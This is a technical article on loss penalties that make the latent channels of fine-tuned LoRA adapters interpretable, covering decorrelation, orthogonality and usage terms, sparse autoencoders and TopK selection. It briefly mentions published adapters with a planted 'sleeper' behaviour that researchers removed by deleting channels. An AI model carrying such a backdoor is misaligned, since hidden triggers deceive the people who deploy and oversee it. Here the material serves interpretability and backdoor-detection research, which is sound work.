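# Regularisers for disentangled and interpretable latent channels in fine-tuned models

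## What is a latent channel, and why is it hard to interpret after ordinary fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning trains an existing neural network further on a narrower set of data, for instance to make a general language model follow instructions. Some fine-tuning methods pass all their changes through a bottleneck, a narrow internal layer with from one to a few hundred coordinates. Each coordinate is called a latent channel. Regularisers for disentangled and interpretable channels are extra terms in the training loss that penalise channels for duplicating each other's activity, pointing in similar directions, or having far more effect than the rest. They are meant to give each channel a single function that a person can understand.

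The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field back to work in the 1980s on how networks spread a concept over many units. Most research in the field concerns whole pretrained models. A fine-tuning update is much smaller, and it is worth inspecting because people often fine-tune on data whose origin they can't check, and anything unwanted the model learns from that data must be stored somewhere in the update.

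### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, each new task then needs another 175 billion numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, $A$ with $r$ rows and $B$ with $r$ columns. For an input vector $x$, which represents one token (a word or piece of a word), the layer's output becomes

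$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the update and the rank $r$ is far smaller than the dimensions of $W$. $A$ starts out random and $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. With $r = 4$, and with adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each GPT-3 task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

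The bottleneck is the vector $Ax$, which has $r$ entries. Write $a_i$ for row $i$ of $A$ and $b_i$ for column $i$ of $B$. Then

$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (a_i \cdot x)\, b_i$$

and every term of the sum is one channel. Its activation $z_i = a_i \cdot x$ measures how far the input points along the read direction $a_i$. The channel then adds its write direction $b_i$ to the layer's output in that amount. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, describe the pair as a condition and a steering vector: when the input looks like this, push the output that way.

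One way to interpret a channel is to collect the texts on which $z_i$ is large, look for what they have in common, then delete the channel and observe what changes. In an ordinary LoRA adapter, this will produce an interpretation, but that interpretation may have little to do with what the adapter does.

### One adapter, many sets of channels

Take any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$ and insert it, together with its inverse, between the two factors:

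$$BA = B(M^{-1}M)A = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

The product is the same, so the model behaves the same on every input, but the bottleneck now holds $MAx$ instead of $Ax$.

An example with two channels illustrates the consequences. Suppose the input has two coordinates, the first large on French text and the second large on questions. Let $A$ be the identity matrix, let $B$ double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged, and set $\alpha/r = 1$. Let $M$ be the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which replaces the two activations with their sum and difference.

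| | Original channels | Channels after the change of basis |
|---|---|---|
| Read direction, channel 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Read direction, channel 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Write direction, channel 1 | (2, 0) | (1, ½) |
| Write direction, channel 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −½) |
| Activations on x = (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| Adapter output on x = (3, 1) | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Output with channel 1 deleted | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |

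No test of the model's outputs can distinguish these adapters. Someone who inspects channel 1 in the original will conclude that it detects French. Someone who inspects it after the change of basis will find that it fires on both French statements and English questions, and will probably give up on interpreting it. Deleting channel 1 from the original removes the French part of the output and leaves the question part intact, whereas deleting it after the change of basis alters both parts.

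*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about word embeddings, which it describes as having no privileged basis. Nothing in the architecture singles out the coordinate axes, so there is no reason to expect meaning to line up with them. *GPart* (2026) concludes that, in LoRA, any quantity computed from $A$ and $B$ that changes under this substitution is a property of the particular matrices chosen to represent the adapter.

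The distortion can be arbitrarily large. In the example, the whole update has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 2.2. If $M$ instead adds ten times the second activation to the first, deleting channel 1 changes the update by about 20, because the two channels carry large contributions that cancel. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves under certain conditions that, with the product $BA$ held fixed, deleting one labelled channel can change the product by any amount from its smallest singular value upwards.

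Kim also examined how much this matters in practice for scores that use gradients to rank parts of a model by importance. Across the models tested, including six trained LoRA adapters, rewriting the parameters preserved the predictions but changed the decisions based on the scores. In the audit with the largest effect, out of 14 pruning audits, pruning attention heads in two equivalent versions of a text classifier, each according to its own scores, left one with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%. This result shows that large effects are possible, but not how large they typically are.

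There is an obvious reply. Training does stop at one particular $A$ and $B$, and perhaps those happen to be a good choice. They might be, but the task loss depends only on the product and so gives no reason to expect it. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) states the condition directly: scores for individual channels mean something only if training breaks the symmetry. Its own method, BayesLoRA, appears to do so. On two adapters for text classification, adding channels in the order of BayesLoRA's relevance scores recovered the learned update much faster than adding the same channels in random order. (An adapter with a single channel mostly escapes the problem, since $M$ is then just a number.)

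### Polysemanticity and superposition

The mixed channel in the example is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. A monosemantic channel responds to one concept that a person would recognise. A change of basis is one way to get polysemantic channels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rotation alone can do this while the underlying feature directions stay at right angles. This kind of mixing can be reversed with the right $M$, though that $M$ has to be found.

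Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, is harder to undo. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out the small values. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) recovers almost all of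 their variation, whereas the best linear decoder recovers half.

Even the best choice of $M$ may therefore not separate an adapter's features. If fine-tuning has stored thirty features in eight channels, no change of basis will give each feature its own channel.

### Sparse autoencoders and TopK selection

The standard tool for superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that approximates a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses a baseline SAE that encodes an activation $x$ as $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$ and decodes it as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{pre}$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, which favours few nonzero entries.

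Gao and colleagues then replaced that penalty with TopK selection, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active entries directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero. In their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of the dictionary's entries became dead, meaning that they stopped activating altogether. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million entries trained on GPT-4.

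Ready-made SAE dictionaries exist for several open models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's GemmaScope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. But a base model's dictionary can fail to capture what fine-tuning changes. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B with an earlier set of Google SAEs. For adapters of rank 4 to 32, at six layers, the study took the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations and used the base model's SAEs to reconstruct it. The relative error exceeded 1.0 in all 24 cases, which is worse than predicting zero every time. SAEs trained on the differences themselves had errors of 0.34 to 0.65.

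The base dictionaries evidently don't describe these differences, but it is less clear how much that reveals about adapters. An SAE trained on full activations will do badly on difference vectors partly because its training data contained nothing with a similar scale or mean. In later layers, the difference also includes the effects of earlier changes on the base model's computation. The study covers one model and one training set.

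Masiak and colleagues put the selection step inside the adapter instead. Their TopKLoRA computes

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\, \mathrm{TopK}_k(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax))$$

with, for Gemma-2-2B, 64 channels per adapted matrix and 8 of them active on each token. Nothing gets reconstructed here: the channels are the update. The selection also ends the free choice of basis, though some freedom remains. In the two-channel example with $k = 1$ and input $(3, 1)$, the original adapter keeps the activation 3 and outputs $(6, 0)$. The rewritten one keeps the activation 4 and outputs $(4, 2)$. They have stopped being the same model.

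### Circuits

A single channel rarely accounts for a whole behaviour. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of components and connections sufficient to carry a particular behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it and checking whether the model still performs. In a fine-tuned model, the components can be channels from adapters at many layers. Earlier channels affect later ones by adding to the model's running state, which the later channels take as input.

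Masiak and colleagues require a circuit to be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if setting its channels to zero removes the behaviour, and sufficient if setting all the other channels to zero preserves it. Size also matters, because small circuits can be checked exhaustively. *Circuit Condensation* points out that a circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can check one by one. A circuit with 400 edges has $2^{400}$ subsets, which is too many to check.

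### The loss with three penalties

Regularisation leaves the adapter's form alone and changes what training rewards. The general loss is

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda_d R_{decorrelation} + \lambda_o R_{orthogonality} + \lambda_u R_{usage}$$

where $L_{task}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of one penalty.

- The decorrelation penalty acts on activations, and grows when different channels rise and fall together across the data.
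- The orthogonality penalty acts on weights, and grows when the read or write directions of different channels overlap.
- The usage penalty acts on frequency of selection, and grows when a step such as TopK picks some channels far more often than others.

In a linear adapter, $L_{task}$ is constant under every change of basis, whereas these penalties depend on $A$ and $B$ separately. Even a light penalty can therefore determine which of many equivalent adapters training reaches.

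One example is interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, a published set of 15 adapters for Gemma-2-2B with a planted behaviour. The model card lists weights of 0.05 for decorrelation, 0.002 for orthogonality and 0.0005 for usage. The three terms have different natural scales, so decorrelation did not necessarily count a hundred times as much as usage. Masiak and colleagues write that they trained on the task loss only, yet the adapters on the card match theirs in base model, number of channels, choice of layers and random seeds. If these are the same adapters, one of the two descriptions is wrong, and it would be unsafe to credit the paper's results to TopK selection alone.

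### Three goals that come apart

"Disentangled" can mean at least three things. Channels may be statistically unrelated, which can be checked by computing correlations on data. Changing one channel may have no side effects, which takes an intervention to establish. Or a person may be able to name each channel with a short description that predicts when it will fire on new text. The three penalties target correlation, geometry and frequency. None of them measures side effects or descriptions, so they don't guarantee the second or third kind of disentanglement.

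The French-and-questions adapter shows that channels can have the first property without separating concepts. Suppose the two input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Their sum and difference are also uncorrelated, since the covariance of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ is the difference of the two variances, which is zero. The read directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are also at right angles. But each channel responds to both French and questions, so deleting either channel disturbs both concepts.

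More interpretable features also don't reliably give better control over a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each SAE two scores. For interpretability, a language model described each feature and then tried to predict which unseen texts would activate it. For control, the researchers amplified the feature while the model was writing, and a judge model rated whether the concept appeared and whether the answer was still fluent and on task. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for control roughly 65% of the time. When the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. These results compare whole SAEs and rely on language models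 as judges for both scores, so they don't rule out a closer link for individual channels. The correlation was also higher (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, though there were only 15 of them.

Gao and colleagues found that, within one family of SAEs, allowing more active entries per token made the entries harder to explain by simple word patterns but made the effects of deleting one entry more contained. They also warn that an explanation can be too broad and still score well. One feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" earned a high score under an earlier automated method. Shi and colleagues add that people can describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it.

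Conversely, Masiak and colleagues removed a planted behaviour from their models by deleting channels, without studying what any of those channels meant individually.

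## What does a decorrelation penalty do to channel activations?

A decorrelation penalty increases the training loss when two channels' activations rise and fall together. If they always do, we cannot distinguish the channels' roles from their activations alone.

### From activations to a penalty

Run a batch of $N$ tokens through the adapter and record the activation of each of its $r$ channels on each token. With four tokens and three channels, the record might look like this:

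| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Token 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

First centre each column by subtracting its mean $\mu_i$ (2, 7 and 7). Then scale it by dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ (1, 5 and 5). Averaging the products of two scaled columns gives their correlation:

$$\tilde z_{ni} = \frac{z_{ni}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \tilde z_{ni}\,\tilde z_{nj}$$

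For the batch above,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & -0.36 \\ 0 & -0.36 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The penalty is the squared distance between $C$ and the identity matrix, which is what $C$ would be if no two channels were correlated:

$$R = \lVert C - I\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 = 2\,(0.8^2 + 0^2 + 0.36^2) \approx 1.54$$

Some implementations penalise only the off-diagonal entries. After scaling, this makes no difference, because every diagonal entry is already 1. Without scaling, the diagonal holds the channels' variances, and penalising the difference from $I$ also pushes each variance towards 1.

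The gradient with respect to one activation is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z_{ni}} = \frac{4}{N\sigma_i}\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}\,(\tilde z_{nj} - C_{ij}\,\tilde z_{ni})$$

The bracketed term compares channel $j$'s activation with the value predicted from channel $i$. On token 1, channel 1 is one standard deviation above its mean, so with a correlation of 0.8, the predicted value for channel 2 is 0.8. The actual value is 1.4, so gradient descent lowers channel 1 on this token. On token 3, channel 2 is only 0.2, well below the prediction, so gradient descent raises channel 1.

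A step of size 1 on channel 1 alone changes its activations to 2.52, 0.52, 3.48 and 1.48. Its correlation with channel 2 falls from 0.80 to 0.46. Its correlation with channel 3 rises from 0 to 0.26, but the total penalty still drops to 0.82. Real training can't adjust activations individually like this. It changes them by updating the read directions, so a change made for one token affects every token that resembles it.

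### Where the formula comes from

The three best-known sources of this penalty had aims other than interpretability. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) introduced the DeCov penalty in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* to reduce overfitting in image classifiers. DeCov centres the activations without scaling them, then sums the squared off-diagonal covariances. Cogswell and colleagues note that setting all the weights to zero minimises the penalty.

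In LoRA, rescaling the weights can reduce a squared-covariance penalty without decorrelating the channels. Dividing $A$ by 10 and multiplying $B$ by 10 leaves the adapter's function and the correlations between channels unchanged, but it shrinks the covariances by a factor of 100 and the penalty by a factor of 10,000. TopK selection doesn't prevent this, since the adapter used by Masiak and colleagues still permits a global positive rescaling, as they note.

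Dividing covariances by the channels' standard deviations turns them into correlations, which a network can't reduce just by shrinking its activations. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) trained an image network on two distorted copies of each picture and correlated the outputs for one copy with the outputs for the other. Training pushes the correlation between the same output on both copies towards 1, so that it responds alike to both, and pushes correlations between different outputs towards 0, which removes redundancy. In a variant without batch normalisation in the hidden layers, replacing correlations with covariances cut accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, from 71.2% to 53.4%.

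*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) went back to penalising covariances and added a second term that penalises any output whose standard deviation falls below 1. This also prevents the model from reducing the covariance penalty by shrinking its outputs.

More recent work applies the penalty closer to latent channels. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) trains a decoder-free SAE using exactly $\lVert C - I\rVert_F^2$, together with a term that keeps variances above zero. Two papers combine decorrelation with LoRA. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) penalises correlations between the outputs of attention heads in a small Qwen model, and *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) uses a Barlow Twins loss to reduce false statements. Neither decorrelates the individual coordinates of the bottleneck $Ax$.

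### How many tokens, and does centring matter?

A correlation computed on one batch is a noisy estimate. For two independent channels, the squared sample correlation averages $1/(N-1)$. Sixty-four independent channels would therefore have an expected penalty of about 16 on a batch of 256 tokens, and about 2 on a batch of 2,048. Part of each update therefore comes from sampling noise. If there are no more tokens than channels, $C$ doesn't have enough rank to equal the identity, so the penalty can't reach zero.

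Language models have an advantage here because every token counts as a sample. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game*, for example, normalises over batch size times text length. Neighbouring tokens are similar, though, so a thousand tokens from one document provide less information than a thousand from different documents. Rarely active channels are a harder problem. If tokens are independent, a channel that fires on 1% of them won't fire at all in about 8% of 256-token batches, which makes its standard deviation zero and its correlations undefined. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the channel's correlations still can't be estimated from that batch.

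*B2P-Corr* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient of a correlation computed within a batch is also biased, and that the bias shrinks in proportion to one over the batch size. The bias arises because the same random batch determines both the correlation's numerator and the standard deviations in its denominator. The paper's remedy is to keep running averages of the means, variances and covariances, and to treat these as constants when computing the gradient. The paper studies correlations between predictions and targets, but a penalty on correlations between channels contains the same ratio. *Scalable and Effective Deep CCA via Soft Decorrelation* (2017) had already pooled batches, by accumulating the covariance matrix from batch to batch and penalising the absolute size of its off-diagonal entries.

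It isn't obvious how precisely the correlations need to be estimated. Zbontar and colleagues found accuracy almost unchanged with batches of 256, even though their network had 8,192 outputs, too many for the correlation matrix of a batch that size to equal the identity. But they wanted a good image classifier, and someone who wants to know whether channels 12 and 40 are unrelated needs better estimates than that.

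Leaving out the centring changes what the penalty measures. Suppose we scale each column of the example to unit length without subtracting its mean, then take products. The result is a cosine similarity:

| Pair of channels | Correlation | Uncentred cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.36 | 0.54 |

Channels 1 and 3 are uncorrelated, but the uncentred formula scores them as near-duplicates because both have large positive means. It also scores the negatively correlated pair as similar. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the cosine between two channels can't be negative either, and the uncentred penalty is largest for channels that are active much of the time.

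### Decorrelated Policy Optimization

The best-known claim that decorrelation makes language models more monosemantic comes from Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. To this they added

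$$L_{dec} = \lVert zz^{T} - I\rVert_F^2$$

with a weight of 0.0001, and named the result Decorrelated Policy Optimization, or DecPO. Here $z$ holds activations from inside one of the model's MLP blocks (the feed-forward parts of each layer), normalised so that the diagonal of $zz^T$ is 1. They describe no centring.

This formula may decorrelate inputs rather than channels. If the rows of $z$ are inputs, $zz^T$ compares inputs with inputs, whereas the matrix $C$ above compares channels with channels. Yan, Xiang and colleagues also compare inputs, measuring "feature decorrelation" as one minus the cosine similarity between activations from different inputs. Suppose there are two inputs and four channels, and the first input activates channels 1 and 2 equally while the second activates channels 3 and 4 equally. The penalty is zero because the inputs share no active channels, even though channels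 1 and 2 are perfectly correlated.

Under some conditions, penalising similar samples is equivalent to penalising correlated dimensions. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) studies these conditions. *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) gives a short version of the result, in which the penalties differ only by a constant if every input has unit length and every dimension has zero mean and equal variance. DecPO normalises by input, but its description doesn't mention normalising by channel. Even where the equivalence holds, the constant can be large. With few inputs and thousands of channels, making the inputs as different as possible still leaves many channels correlated.

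Yan, Xiang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument linking decorrelation to superposition. For a linear model $Z = WX$ with $W^TW = D$ diagonal and $X^TX = I$, they conclude that $Z^TZ = X^TDX = D$. The last equality holds if $D$ is a multiple of the identity, but it fails for $D = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ when $X$ is a 45-degree rotation, because the off-diagonal entries of $X^TDX$ are then −0.5. So the derivation doesn't establish that uncorrelated activations mean monosemantic neurons.

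The evidence comes from several proxies. For GPT-2 models, the proxy was the product of a neuron's input weight norm and its bias, which rose in the earlier layers after DPO and fell in later ones. Llama models have no such biases, so the paper instead compares their activations across 1,000 sampled texts. DPO made the activations more different from each other, and DecPO kept them more different late in training. DecPO also increased the variance across dimensions in deeper layers, which the paper interprets as sparser activation. The paper also lists the vocabulary words closest to the most prominent MLP dimensions. In the last layer of a model trained on toxicity data, these included "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". That list covers a DecPO model with no DPO model for comparison, and none of the other proxies measures whether a person could say what a given neuron responds to.

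The main results concern behaviour. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer continued a toxic prompt harmlessly, reframed a negative thought positively, or avoided flattering the user's views, depending on the dataset. The comparison included DPO with an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of activations.

| Model | Method | Toxicity | Reframing | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | DPO | 44.0 | 45.6 | 11.1 |
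| | DPO with L1 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 13.3 |
| | DecPO | 56.0 | 53.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | DPO | 30.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| | DPO with L1 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 67.0 |
| | DecPO | 43.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | DPO | 56.0 | 78.3 | 13.3 |
| | DPO with L1 | 58.0 | 83.6 | 11.1 |
| | DecPO | 57.0 | 84.2 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat plain DPO in all nine comparisons and L1 in eight. The paper's text says it beat L1 in all nine, but L1 is one point ahead on toxicity with Llama 3. The figures have no error bars. Most of the sycophancy scores are multiples of 1/45, which would fit a test set of about 45 questions. If so, Llama 3's gain on sycophancy is two answers. The toxicity test counts refusals as failures, and Yan, Xiang and colleagues report that the chat models mostly refuse, so some of the gain on that test could come from refusing less often.

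Still, nine out of nine is hard to attribute to luck alone. The penalty plausibly works as a regulariser. Yan, Xiang and colleagues argue that DPO overfits small preference datasets and that more varied activations counteract this, which could happen without any neuron becoming monosemantic. They found that performance depended heavily on which layer was penalised, with middle layers best for toxicity and very early ones best for reframing. By contrast, *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* reports differences of no more than two points on any benchmark as the decorrelated layer moves between 7 and 23.

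Later work has not settled whether monosemanticity helps a model. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* replied to earlier research that favoured suppressing monosemantic neurons, partly because larger models seemed to have fewer of them. Yan, Xiang and colleagues found no consistent relation between monosemanticity and model size among GPT-2-style models. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) supports their side, reporting that monosemantic features make models more robust. Like the earlier research, *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) finds that monosemanticity falls with scale, using a different score on 1,000 random neurons per model size, and it develops a method for inhibiting monosemanticity. A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), presents both positions and calls the question unsettled. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), repeats the DecPO claim and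 describes decorrelation as an effective indicator of monosemanticity, which goes further than the experiments do, given what $zz^T$ compares.

### A pilot that did decorrelate channels

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tested a penalty on correlation between channels. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, from scratch on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs. For each pair of channels with correlation $\rho$, the penalty was $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, which is close to $\rho^2/2$ when $\rho$ is small. To save computation, they sampled up to 128 channels in each of at most six layers and applied the penalty on every second batch.

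| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Mean overlap between channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.36% | 0.103 |
| 0.01 | 76.97% | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 77.48% | 0.034 |

If all pairs were equally correlated, an overlap of 0.103 would mean a correlation of about 0.43, and 0.034 a correlation of about 0.26. So the penalty removed a good deal of overlap without an obvious loss of accuracy. But each row is a single training run with the same random seed (42), and the accuracies differ by at most half a point, so the drop at 0.01 and the rise at 0.1 could both be noise.

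The main experiments in the same paper, on networks without the penalty, give a reason to want less overlap between channels. Safaai and colleagues deleted a channel, then replaced it with a reconstruction from the eight most useful other channels in its layer. Among channels whose deletion did measurable harm, the median reconstruction repaired about two thirds of the damage. When channels can replace each other this way, deleting one can make it look less important than it is. The pilot didn't test whether decorrelated channels are harder to replace or examine what they respond to.

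### Uncorrelated channels can still depend on each other

Correlation detects only linear relationships. Let $z$ take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let a second channel compute $z^2$. The first channel determines the second completely, yet their covariance is $E[z^3] - E[z]E[z^2] = 0$, so the pair adds nothing to the penalty. The same is true for any distribution of $z$ that is symmetric around zero with finite moments. A ReLU rules out this example by removing the negative values, but other nonlinear dependence can remain.

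The penalty can be strengthened by applying it to the outputs of an extra network placed on top of the features. Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) analysed this approach in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*. If the extra network is linear, decorrelating its outputs only makes the features uncorrelated. If it is wide, random and nonlinear, decorrelating its outputs makes each pair of features independent. In the example, one of the nonlinear functions might approximate $z^2$, which would expose the relationship. Bardes and colleagues included such an "expander" in VICReg for this reason, with layers 8,192 units wide. A penalty computed directly on an adapter's channels has no expander, so it can guarantee only that the channels are uncorrelated.

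Even pairwise independent channels can be redundant. Suppose channels 1 and 2 each fire on half of all tokens, independently of each other, and channel 3 fires exactly when one of them fires and the other doesn't. Any two of the three channels are independent, but together they determine the third. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) extends Barlow Twins to such higher-order redundancies.

### Channels that never fire together

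A clean set of channels might well include mutually exclusive ones, such as one for French text and one for German. Suppose each fires at strength 1 on 10% of tokens, never at the same time as the other. Their covariance is $0 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.01$ and each has a variance of 0.09, so their correlation is −0.11. To bring it to zero, the channels would have to fire together on 1% of tokens. The penalty is therefore lower when the channels sometimes confuse French and German than when they separate them perfectly.

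The penalty is small at this frequency, since a correlation of −0.11 adds only 0.012 for each of its two entries in the correlation matrix. It is much larger for common channels. If each fires on 30% of tokens, the correlation is −0.43 and each entry adds 0.18. TopK selection also makes some negative correlation unavoidable. If exactly 8 of 64 channels fire on every token, and all are used equally often, the average correlation between two channels' on/off states is −1/63.

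One remedy is to penalise positive correlations only. *MetaSAEs* (2026) measured co-activation for about 209 million pairs of SAE features on GPT-2 large and found that roughly 76% were negatively correlated, nearly all of them very weakly. The strongest positive correlations reached about 0.13. The paper's penalty acts on that positive tail and leaves the rest more or less unchanged, but it increases reconstruction error by 9.3%.

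The uncentred formula handles this case well. Non-negative channels that never fire together have a cosine of zero, while independent channels that each fire 10% of the time have a cosine of 0.10. Leaving out the centring gave misleading results for the pairs in the first example, but here it favours mutual exclusion among sparse channels. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the concepts exclude each other.

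### Concepts that occur together

The most serious objection is that some concepts really are correlated. If most of the French texts in the fine-tuning data are questions, an accurate French channel and an accurate question channel must be correlated too. The penalty can fall only if at least one of them becomes less accurate.

In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021), Funke, Vicol and colleagues solved a simple case exactly. They estimated two quantities with a correlation of 0.8 from noisy measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$. Ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the quantities' variance. When they required the two latent variables to be independent, this fell to 69.8%, and the estimate of the first quantity became $1.07x_1 - 0.46x_2$. Each estimate was now a mixture of one quantity minus a good part of the other. The result applies directly to a decorrelation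 penalty because the variables are jointly Gaussian, which makes them independent whenever they are uncorrelated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that when the true factors are correlated but a generative model assumes independent latents, a disentangled representation can't reach the best likelihood, so training favours an entangled one.

In a plain LoRA adapter, even a tiny decorrelation penalty weight can eventually remove all correlations between channels, because the right change of basis does so without increasing the task loss. A small weight is therefore not a safer alternative to the strict independence requirement that Funke and colleagues imposed. With TopK selection, removing correlations can increase the task loss, so a small weight offers some protection.

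Channels may mix correlated concepts with or without the penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data containing two features. When the second feature could occur only alongside the first, the latent included some of the second, at about a quarter of the strength of the first. When the features tended to avoid each other, it included a negative amount of the second. SAEs with two latents learned both features correctly when the features were correlated or anti-correlated. But when one feature can occur only alongside the other, a second latent leads to absorption, where the latent for the general feature stops firing whenever the specific feature is present. An adapter with a few dozen channels probably has fewer than it needs, so mixed channels in a regularised adapter aren't evidence against the penalty without a comparison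 to an unregularised adapter of the same size. However, Chanin and colleagues attribute the mixing to the reconstruction loss, which adapters don't have, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to them.

Breaking some correlations can also be useful. Cogswell and colleagues trained a network to read two digits side by side, where the left digit gave some information about the right one in training but none in testing. Accuracy on the right digit was 96.75% with no regulariser, 97.39% with dropout (which randomly switches units off) and 97.99% with DeCov. In Funke and colleagues' example, the ordinary regression likewise lost about four points once the correlation disappeared. But the penalty applies equally to correlations that are accidents of the dataset and those that last beyond it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show why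 keeping the lasting ones might help a network. When a model stores the words of internet texts in superposition, it arranges words that tend to occur together so that they reinforce each other.

Funke and colleagues propose penalising only the dependence that remains once the concept's label is known. Among texts already known to be French, for example, the French channel's remaining variation shouldn't reveal whether the text is a question. In their linear example, this method explained 90.9% of the variance both with and without the correlation, and each estimate depended only on its own measurement. The method needs labels, though they also report gains with weaker supervision. For an adapter trained on data of unknown origin, nobody has a list of the concepts to label.

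*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) rewards latents whose recombinations are valid under rules fixed in advance, and uses neither labels nor a correlation penalty. On synthetic images of three-dimensional shapes, correlating up to three pairs of factors lowered one disentanglement score from 0.84 to about 0.80, a drop within the spread between runs. Such rules are fairly easy to state for parts of an image, but it is much less clear what they would be for the channels of a language model.

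## What does an orthogonality penalty do to channel directions?

An orthogonality penalty increases the training loss when two channels point in similar directions. It depends only on the weights, so it has no sampling noise, but it is also unaffected by which channels are active on which tokens.

### From directions to a penalty

The write directions are the columns of $B$. The matrix $B^TB$ contains their dot products, with $b_i \cdot b_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Directions at right angles have a dot product of zero, so the simplest penalty adds up the squared off-diagonal entries:

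$$R_{raw} = \sum_{i \neq j} (b_i \cdot b_j)^2$$

For read directions, the same formula applies to $AA^T$.

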